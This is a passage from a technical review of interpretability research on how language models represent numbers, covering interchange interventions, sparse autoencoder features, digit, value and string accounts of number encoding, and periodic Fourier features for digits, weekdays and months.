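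For example, the original prompt might be 36+59= and the counterfactual 41+12=. Swapping R's value from the counterfactual into the original should change the model's answer from 95 to 93 if R has isolated the last digit of the answer, or to 53 if R has captured the whole answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the one the hypothesis predicts. Mueller and colleagues used it to look for a carry. Swapping the carry from 30+47= into 17+25= should change 42 to 32, because 0+7 produces no carry. The best subspace they found in Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of only 65%.

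A high accuracy would not have settled the question, because the search can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model. Suppose the first coordinate of a small two-dimensional stream is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, and no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is 0 on all normal prompts, but pushing it down to −1 would lower the answer by ten. Let R be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, and swap from a sum without a carry, (−1, 0), into a sum with one, (1, 0). The formula gives (0, −1), so the second coordinate is now −1 although it was 0 on both prompts. The answer drops by ten, as the carry hypothesis predicts, even though the model never uses the carry coordinate.

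Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that this happens in real models. In Pythia-1B, they found a subspace through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a connection that English doesn't have. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a slightly more flexible version of the method, which could also stretch two dimensions, and found a subspace that controlled the carry well. But removing that subspace lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random ones left it at about 99.1%. The team accepts that this alone isn't proof, since models can compensate for missing parts. They also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In Pythia-1B, the corresponding two directions lined up for the subject's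 grammatical number, a feature the model plausibly does use.

### How far to trust learned features

If sparse autoencoder features match the model's own concepts, they should make it easier to classify text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained some classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations and others on a small set of autoencoder features, usually 16 or 128.

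One study tested whether autoencoder features would help someone who already had the plain methods. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Adding the autoencoder features to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The features also didn't help on average when the researchers used fewer examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

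An earlier study found a small advantage for autoencoder features, which the team thinks may be due to a weak baseline. When the team pooled features over all the tokens of a prompt but limited the plain probes to the last token, the features did better 19.6% of the time. That fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also combine tokens.

A good feature can still lose to a plain probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the property in question. The individual failures are more worrying for anyone who relies on labels. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts and did not activate on the French phrase itself. A feature that seems to represent the number seven might also respond only to the numeral 7. Another feature scored 0.989 at identifying places in Italy, but its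 machine-written label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, autoencoder features were also no better than the individual numbers in the hidden vector at isolating quantities such as the carry.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove labels wrong. They suspected that many features labelled "reasoning" respond to words that are common in written reasoning, such as "wait". The L1 penalty gives a reason to expect this, because it erases signals weaker than λ/2, as shown earlier, and reduces stronger ones by λ/2. If λ/2 is 0.3, a constant signal of strength 1 for the word "wait" survives at 0.7. A varied signal of the same total strength, spread over 100 directions, has a strength of about 0.1 in each and almost entirely disappears.

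The team used 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They inserted a few of each feature's favourite tokens into ordinary text, and 45 to 90% of the features became significantly more active. (That range includes small effects. In the combinations with Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, 23 to 66% showed a large one.)

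The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to. Ordinary text counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature above half of its highest activation on the original examples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a real reasoning feature, and many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

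Digit features might do better on these tests, because "ends in 5" is a much more precise label than "reasoning". The team also notes that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests would miss. The injection test needs some adjustment for digits, since inserting 47 into a recipe should activate a feature for numbers ending in 7 but not a feature for an answer that will end in 7.

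### A protocol for "the answer ends in 5"

Suppose a search in Llama 3.1 8B has found a feature with a high AUROC for sums that end in 5. Before looking at any results, the researcher decides where to measure the feature (at the last token before the answer) and what counts as active (for example, more than half of its maximum), so that she can't adjust these rules later to make the label fit.

She then draws the operand grid. If the label is right, the grid has 20 falling diagonals, for the sums 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. A feature for the token 5 would instead produce a cross, with a vertical and a horizontal line at 5. A feature for all multiples of 5 would produce 40 diagonals. This last alternative is realistic because the one strong neuron that Arora and colleagues found for remainders modulo 5 works against the output when the sum is *not* divisible by 5.

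The grid can't expose a feature that works in only one written format, because every cell uses the same format. The researcher needs further prompts for that:

| What the feature might respond to instead | Control prompt | If the label is right | If the alternative is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the token 5 | 5+12= (17) | silent | active |
| only the token 5 | 62+33= (95) | active | silent |
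| all multiples of 5 | 62+28= (90) | silent | active |
| only sums written as a+b= | The sum of 62 and 33 is | active | silent |
| only sums written in numerals | sixty-two plus thirty-three equals | active | silent |

A researcher testing the label should use many prompts of each kind, with different numbers. They should include subtractions such as 82−37=, since the label refers to the answer and not to the sum. Subtractions also provide more mistakes to study, because Llama 3.1 8B got 88% of them right in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compared with 96% of the additions. If the model outputs 44 when the correct answer is 45, an active feature is tracking the correct answer, and an inactive one may be tracking the answer the model is about to give.

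If the feature passes, she tests what it does. On 62+31=, whose answer is 93, she sets the feature to the strength it has on 62+33= and turns off any feature she has found for answers ending in 3. The model should now output 95, and she can compute E with r = 93 and r′ = 95. If 90 also becomes more likely, the feature probably promotes all multiples of 5. If the answer becomes 55 or 75, the change has also altered the tens digit. She repeats the experiment with control features of similar size, which should not favour 95.

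Finally, she sets the feature to zero on 100 correctly answered prompts whose answers end in 5 and 100 whose answers don't. Accuracy should fall more on the first set, though perhaps not by much if other features promote the same digit. A feature that fails only on the prompts in words and the subtractions may still be worth keeping, with the narrower label "the sum ends in 5, in problems written as a+b=".

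## Whether models store a number's digits or its value

A feature for "ends in 7" can exist only if the model represents a number's last digit. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token, so it isn't obvious that it would represent the last digit. It could instead place 375 on a number line between 374 and 376, or represent it as text that looks like 315 and 3750.

### Three accounts and what they predict

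On the digit account, the model stores 375 as a 3 in the hundreds place, a 7 in the tens place and a 5 in the ones place, each in its own directions. On the value account, it stores the number's size as a position along one direction. On the string account, two numbers have similar representations if their written forms are similar. The usual measure of string similarity is *edit distance* (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

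| | Digits | Value | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a probe should be able to read | each digit | the size of the number | how alike two numbers look |
| What an intervention should turn 375 into | 325, after a change to the tens digit | 376 or 380, after a small push | no definite prediction |
| Likely wrong answers when 833 is correct | 633, 823 | 831, 834 | 633, 823, 83 |

The digit and string accounts are hard to tell apart because numbers that share most of their digits are usually only a few edits from each other. Pairs such as 12 and 123 would distinguish the two accounts, because one insertion turns 12 into 123 but the numbers don't have the same digit in the ones, tens or hundreds place.

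### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in addition. For 132+238+324+139, which equals 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one incorrect digit. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on longer sums.

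Errors of exactly 10 or 100 in these sums could also come from carrying mistakes, even if the model has stored every number correctly. In a second task, which avoids this problem, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. If it compared the numbers as positions on a line, it should do worst when only the ones digit differs. But it was right 94% of the time for the ones digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

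The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2,000 on its own and trained circular probes on 1,800 of them. There was a separate probe for each digit, with the base as its period. They converted the probe's output back into an angle, and the angle into a digit. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right. These are some of the results on the 200 held-out numbers, averaged over all layers from layer 3 onwards:

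| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 7 | 8% | 5% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2000 (the whole value at once) | 0% | 0% |

Bases 7 to 12 are equally demanding because 2,000 has four digits in each, but only the base-10 probes work. Base 5 probably does fairly well because 5 divides 10. In the best layer, the base-10 probes reached 96% for Llama and 100% for Mistral. A digit code is less surprising in Mistral, which receives one digit per token.

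The comparison with the whole value is less fair because neighbouring numbers in base 2000 are only 0.18° apart on the circle, while neighbouring digits in base 10 are 36° apart. A probe that is off by 1° would still get a digit right but would miss the value by five or six. The 0% accuracy therefore rules out a precise circle of values but not a rough representation of size. Levy and Geva suggest that models might store digits because of this tolerance for small errors. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but it is too small to change any digit stored separately.

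The digit probes for Llama were trained only on numerals, but at layer 14 they also correctly decoded 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty". The string account doesn't predict this, since "twenty-two" and 22 have no characters in common.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=". In the layer 3 activity at the number, they reversed the part along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit halfway round the circle, so 7 becomes 2 and the output should be 325. The output exactly matched the intended one 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the ones. A similar intervention along a linear value direction produced the intended output less than 1% of the time.

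About half of the outputs were at least close, meaning roughly no further off than a mistake of one in the changed digit. This criterion is loose for the hundreds digit, since up to a fifth of the numbers from 0 to 999 would satisfy it. The team also had to add the reversed part back at 19 times its measured strength, the largest factor at which the model still produced numbers. They reasoned that the model might also encode the number in other ways, which the edit had to outweigh. So the digit circles can affect the output, but other things may affect it too.

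### Position on a number line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for the value directly. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained linear probes on the models' activity to predict log₂ of each number. "Linearly" in the title refers to how the probe reads the activity, while the numbers are on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds the same amount.

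The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values in every layer, but number length alone could produce a strong correlation. The numbers ranged from tens to billions, with equally many problems of each length. If the numbers of each length were spread evenly, digit count alone would explain about 99% of the variation in log₂. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe's predictions did form flat lines, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely. Even so, fewer than half of the predictions in any layer were within 1% of the right number, which is too imprecise for exact addition.

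Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's activity in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the answer. The output became larger in 73% of cases. In one example, the answer to 2936+3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The result shows that the direction affects the output, but not whether it represents the number's value or its digits, because changing the leading digit from 6 to 8 would also count as a success.

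Another of their experiments supports the digit account. They took 5678+1234 and replaced Mistral's activity at one digit of 5678 with its activity at the same position in 9999:

| Digit replaced at layer 8 | Output | The sum this output answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678+1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678+1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978+1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698+1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679+1234 |

A probe can read the value of the whole number 9999 at its last digit. If later layers took the value from that position, the last replacement should have changed the answer to 11233, but it changed the answer by only 1. At least in this model and at this depth, the model takes only one digit from a position where the whole value is readable.

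Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found better evidence that models represent size. They used pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, where one number is in scientific notation, so the digits of the two numbers don't line up by place value. A single linear probe in Mistral 7B read the log-magnitude of both kinds of number with a median error of 2.3%, which rose to 19% on numbers in scientific papers. However, they had to train the probe on both notations. Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, so the model may not naturally represent both on the same number line.

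Comparing the probe's size estimates was also no better than guessing when two numbers were within about 15% of each other. A different probe, applied at the end of the question, identified the larger number more than 93% of the time in all seven open models. The models often failed to use this information when they answered in words. They were right only 50 to 70% of the time, and Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number.

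In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between the representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, differences between the numbers on a logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88% of the variation in these distances, while ordinary differences explained 14 to 32%. Cacioli also compared the effects of a number's size and how many digits it has, and found that size explained 55 to 63% of the variation and the number of digits explained 8 to 15%. This comparison didn't test which digits a number has, and nearly all of the larger numbers were round, so it gives little evidence about whether the model stores 375 as a 3, a 7 and a 5.

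In early layers, pushing the activity along the size direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing it in random directions. The ratio was only 1.2 in later layers, even though the logarithmic pattern was clearest there.

### Numbers as strings

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a logarithmic distance:

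d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This distance is one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant that handles zero. By this measure, 785 is much closer to 791 (0.008) than to 685 (0.13). By edit distance, 785 is closer to 685 (one replacement) than to 791 (two replacements).

The researchers also repeated the ratings with each number written inside int() or str(), the programming notation for treating something as an integer or as text. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the models:

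| Prompt | Both measures | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

Size mattered more in every condition, but edit distance still explained some additional variation when the prompt marked the numbers as integers. Edit distance mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance alone explained 11% of the variation for ordinary numbers and 37% for numbers in base 4, while the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%.

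Linear probes in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, applied at the end of the prompt, predicted the logarithmic distance between the two numbers with a correlation of 0.92 and the edit distance with a correlation of 0.65. But the instruction to compare the numbers comes before that point, so the probes read the result of a comparison, which may not reflect how the model stores either number on its own.

String similarity can also lead to wrong decisions. In one test, models needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose between a test tube with 685 and one with 791. On three-digit problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11%, and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47%, 19% and 0.4%. These errors are clear evidence that the models don't rely only on value, but they don't favor a string explanation over a digit explanation,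 because 785 and 685 also share their tens and ones digits.

### Separate neurons for ones, tens and hundreds

If a model stores digits separately, it might also calculate with them separately. *Modular Arithmetic*, by Baeumel and colleagues, tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B, all of which receive and produce a three-digit number as one token. The researchers used sums and subtractions without carries or borrows, and gave every MLP neuron a *Fisher score* for each digit position:

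F = Σ n꜀(μ꜀ − μ)² / Σ n꜀σ꜀²

Each *c* is a pair of digits in that position, such as 7 and 1 in the ones place of 347+231. There are n꜀ prompts with that pair, and the neuron's activation on them has mean μ꜀ and variance σ꜀². Its mean activation over all prompts is μ. A neuron has a high score if its activation depends almost entirely on the two digits in that position.

The team then took the neurons with high scores for one position and replaced their activations with those from another prompt. For example, 123+456 is 579 and 123+562 is 685. Moving the ones-digit neurons from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 579 to 575. Moving the tens-digit neurons should give 589, and moving the hundreds-digit neurons 679. This is how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of sums:

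| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The rates for subtraction were similar in Olmo but lower in the Llama models, down to 7.5% for the tens digit in the 70B model. An intervention would rarely change one digit and leave the other two alone by accident, so these rates are good evidence that the models process digit positions at least partly separately. When the second sum had a carry, the intervention still mostly changed only the chosen digit, so the carry probably comes from somewhere else.

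The separation is far from complete. Moving the ones-digit neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised that of an answer with the wrong tens digit by 11 points. The groups are also very large, containing an average of 60% of the neurons in the layers the team studied in Llama 3 8B. They hardly overlapped when the researchers required a Fisher score of at least 0.7, but the interventions on the ones and tens worked best with lower thresholds, 0.6 and 0.5.

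By contrast, in Gemma 2 9B, which produces one digit at a time, 70 to 90% of the neurons in the relevant layers responded to the hundreds digit at the "=" sign. A group of neurons for the tens digit was present in only a few layers, and there was none for the ones digit. This makes sense because the model only has to produce the hundreds digit at that point. Someone who looked for a ones-digit feature there would find nothing, even though the model goes on to answer correctly.

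### When each part of the answer becomes readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct at the last token before the answer. Yan also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's residual stream to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there.

| What the method reads | When it becomes reliable |
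|---|---|
| whether the problem has the form a+b, b+a or a+a | by about layer 14 |
| whether there is a carry in each place | by about layer 19 |
| the sum | by about layer 19 |
| each digit of the sum | after about layers 25 to 28 |
| the correct answer as the top token (logit lens) | first at layers 23 to 31 |

The design of the probes gives a reason to doubt that this order shows the model computing a value first and splitting it into digits later. The sum probes had to distinguish totals within groups such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies. A probe that can tell 503 from 507 at layer 19 must be reading something that depends on the last digit. The digit probes may have needed later layers because their task was harder. They had to find the same digit across all three-digit sums, with about 100 examples of each digit, while the sum probes had 400 examples of each total. Yan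 also ran no interventions to check whether the model uses what the probes read.

### How far the accounts are compatible

The three accounts are compatible, because a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has room for several codes. The digit probes do rule out a model that stores only a number's position on a line, because the last digit returns to 0 every ten steps and a linear function of a steadily rising position can't reproduce that cycle.

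The reverse argument, that a model must store a number's value if a linear probe can read it, is weaker. If the digits were stored only as circles, a linear probe could recover about 63% of the variation in the value of numbers up to 999, and would typically be wrong by about 175. The size probes in Mistral 7B did much better, so this model must have something besides circles, but not necessarily a number line. Gould and colleagues found a separate direction for each last digit in Pythia-1.4B. If a model had such directions for every place, a linear probe could weight them by 100, 10 and 1 and read the exact value, even though the model itself had never combined the digits.

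In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) showed that how accurately a number can be read from its embedding depends heavily on the probe. Their probe compares the embedding with a pattern of sine waves for each integer. It identified held-out numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in nearly all of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried, where linear probes had been much less accurate. The exact value can therefore be read, but from features that repeat, as digits do. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the probe did poorly even though the model got more than 99% of simple sums and subtractions right. That model presumably stores numbers in some other way.

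Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared two methods on numbers that are several tokens long. From the last token of such a number in a 1B Llama model, a sine-wave probe recovered the previous group of digits 99% of the time. A general-purpose tool for translating activity into tokens recovered it only about 50% of the time, which would have made it seem that the model had lost much of this information.

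The other methods are also limited in what they can detect. A regression on log₂ can only detect a number's size, and a Fisher score for pairs of digits can only select neurons by digit. A regression on edit distance and logarithmic distance splits the effect between those two, even if the real cause is a shared digit in the same place. A fair comparison would have to test all three accounts on the same activity and then check which of the codes change the answer.

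Sometimes a neuron's activity fits both descriptions. *Modular Arithmetic* assigns one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B to the hundreds group, and this neuron is active when the answer is between 900 and 999. Those are also the three-digit answers whose hundreds digit is 9, so testing on three-digit answers can't distinguish tracking the digit from tracking the answer's rough size.

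## Periodic features and how they relate to digits

Levy and Geva's circular probes gave each digit a circle of its own. A model can also place the whole number on several circles at once, each with a different period. On the circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 360° × n/T, so it returns to the same point every time it grows by T. Signals of this kind are *periodic features*, also known as Fourier features. Each takes up two directions in the model's activity, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. (Period 2 needs only one, because its sine is zero at every whole number.)

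### The angles of 37

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle between neighbouring numbers | What the angle tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 37 is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 36° | it ends in 7 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 3.6° | it ends in 37 |

The first two rows are enough to determine the last digit. Numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 end in 2 or 7, and only 7 is odd.

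The circle with period 100 could in principle determine both digits by itself, but if the model's reading is off by up to 15°, 37 could be anything from 33 to 41. The other three circles can still be read correctly with that much error, as can Levy and Geva's digit circles. They show that the last digit is 7, and 37 is the only number from 33 to 41 that ends in 7. Several imprecise angles can therefore determine an exact number together, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combined "near 92" with "ends in 5".

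### Finding the periods

To find out which periods a model uses, researchers apply a discrete Fourier transform to its number embeddings. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N−1. In Llama 3, N is 1,000. The transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn)

where the sum runs over all N numbers and ν is a multiple of 1/N. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine wave that complete ν cycles per number. For each coordinate of the embedding, F(ν) measures how closely the thousand values follow such a wave. The *power* ‖F(ν)‖² adds up the result over all coordinates, so it picks up a wave in any direction. A peak at period T means that the power at frequency 1/T is well above the power at nearby frequencies.

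A pattern can repeat every ten numbers without being a smooth wave. A feature for "ends in 7" is on for one number and off for the next nine, and to build such a spike out of waves one also needs frequencies of 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10. These correspond to periods of 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. (Higher multiples add nothing, because at whole numbers a wave with frequency 6/10 looks just like one with frequency 4/10.)

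### Ten digits or five waves

The exact relationship between digits and waves is a short formula. Let I(n) be 1 if n ends in the digit d, and 0 otherwise. Then

I(n) = (1/10) Σ exp(2πik(n−d)/10), for k = 0 to 9

If n ends in d, then n−d is a multiple of 10, every term is 1, and the total is 10/10 = 1. Otherwise, each term is the previous one multiplied by z = exp(2πi(n−d)/10). The sum of ten such terms is (1−z¹⁰)/(1−z), which is zero because z¹⁰ = 1 and z ≠ 1.

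Pairing the terms for k and 10−k removes the imaginary parts. With m = n−d,

I(n) = (1/10) × [1 + 2cos(36°m) + 2cos(72°m) + 2cos(108°m) + 2cos(144°m) + cos(180°m)]

So a digit feature is a constant plus five waves. Conversely, the wave cos(36°n) is the sum of the ten digit features, each weighted by cos(36°d) for its digit d. There are also ten periodic functions. These are one constant, a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, and a single wave for period 2. The digit features and the periodic features are two bases for the same ten-dimensional space, which contains every function of the last digit.

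The tens digit works the same way with period 100. "The tens digit is 3" is on for ten numbers in a row and then off for ninety, so it needs waves with periods such as 100, 50 and 20.

A model with only periods 2, 5 and 10 lacks four of the ten dimensions needed to form an exact digit feature by adding waves, but one nonlinear step can make up for this. If m is the difference between a digit and the target digit, the sum cos(36°m) + cos(72°m) + cos(180°m) is 3 at the target digit and at most 0.5 at any other, so a neuron with a threshold of 1 would be active only on the target digit.

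### Telling the two descriptions apart

Because each description converts into the other, a successful probe for "ends in 7" doesn't show whether the model has a separate feature for 7 or uses a circular representation. The same is true of a successful circular probe. Other observations can distinguish the two.

The relative height of the peaks is one clue to how a model represents digits. If a model represented the ten digits as vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the power would be the same at all five periods. A model that stores only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would have no peak at period 3⅓.

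A more informative test is to reverse the period-2 part of a number that ends in 7. If the model uses ten separate digit directions, this leaves 80% of the signal for 7 and adds 20% for each even digit, so later layers should still read a 7. If it uses circles, the number becomes even. It ends in 2 if only periods 2 and 5 are present, and in 6 or 8 if there is also an equally strong circle with period 10. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* switched off two neurons that track parity in Llama 3.1 8B, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This is the closest existing result, and it favours circles, at least where the model computes sums.

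Finding ten digit features in a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that the language model represents the digits separately, because the autoencoder can create the separation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features available, the autoencoders divided the circle into arcs and gave each feature its own arc, since this lowers the loss. Ten digits on one circle could be split into ten features in the same way. However, the autoencoders stopped doing this when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real model activity may. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that in autoencoders trained on language models, some features cover a small stretch of a curve, while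 others help to reconstruct all of it.

### Size and remainder in GPT-2 XL

The idea that language models add with periodic features goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues' *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. Using the logit lens, they found that the model's intermediate predictions between layers 20 and 30 were seldom right but often within 10 of the correct answer.

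Zhou and colleagues next looked at which numbers each layer promotes. For 15+93, most MLP layers promote numbers near 108, and the one in layer 33 promotes all even numbers. The attention output of layer 40 has its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10. They concluded that the model uses waves with long periods to approximate the size of the answer and waves with short periods to determine its remainders. Long waves can't determine remainders well because they barely change from one number to the next. A cosine with period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 109, while one with period 2 falls from 1 to −1 over the same step.

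To test this, they removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of the model's layers. This was the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention | From the MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the theory. Without long waves in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The MLPs clearly provide most of the information about size. The evidence that attention provides the remainders is weaker. Removing the short waves from both parts did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must also provide some of the remainders.

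The number embeddings of GPT-2 XL have peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Periods 5 and 2.5 can together express any function of the remainder after division by 5, and period 2 adds parity. Ten equally separate digits would also produce a peak at period 3⅓, which isn't among the reported peaks, so these embeddings look more like a few circles than ten digit features.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller GPT-2 on addition from scratch. It reached 54% accuracy, but 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen pre-trained embeddings. They attribute the improvement to periodic features, though other information about numbers in the embeddings might also help. Their data on the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are even less specific. All the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, which separate digit features would also predict.

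### The same waves in other models

Kadlčík and colleagues used a sine-wave probe to read exact numbers from embeddings. The probe has a fixed list of sine and cosine values for each integer from 0 to 999. It learns to map both the embedding and these lists into a 100-dimensional space, then picks the integer whose list matches the embedding best. Since every integer has a list, the probe can identify 42 without seeing the embedding of 42 in training. As a check, the team shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, and accuracy fell to zero.

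They also found some evidence that models use the pattern. In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. The team adjusted only these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on problems involving these numbers then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. Four numbers are a small sample, but the adjustment shouldn't have helped the model if the pattern existed only in the probe.

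Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, but other tokens that the models share showed no such match. They then built a stricter probe, in which every component must be a single sine wave, and used it on numbers in ordinary sentences. It usually read more than 90% of new numbers correctly. A probe trained on one layer of the smallest Llama also worked on most other layers, but not the first or last. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences.

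In a further experiment, they took problems that a model had got wrong and pushed its activity towards the wave pattern of the right answer. At the best setting for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The method can't correct errors when the answer isn't already known, but it does show that later layers can use the pattern.

### Circles for weekdays and months

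A circle takes up two directions, and neither means much alone. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when such a group should count as one feature. A feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude vary independently, while dog breeds with one direction per breed are never active together. Points spaced around a circle can't be split in either way. The horizontal position narrows the vertical one down to two values, so the two aren't independent. A straight line also meets a circle at two points at most, so no choice of axes makes one coordinate zero for most of the points.

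Whether the representation of last digits is reducible depends on which directions one includes. If the ten last digits have ten independent directions, "ends in 7" splits off from the other nine because no number has two last digits, so the representation is reducible. In the plane with period 10 alone, the same digits form a ring of ten points, which is irreducible.

To search for such features, the team grouped features of a sparse autoencoder with similar directions, then tested whether each group's activity could be split. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, 20th-century years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. All three form circles in calendar order, and Mistral 7B also has circles for weekdays and months.

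The researchers then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems right. They replaced the position on the circle at the token for the starting day or month with that of another day or month, and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity at that token, so the circle carries the starting day or month. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

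Llama 3.1 8B seems to do month arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by moving around a circle of months. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, it handles "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 into February. The sum is present by layer 18, but a circle for the answer can't be found reliably before layers 22 to 25.

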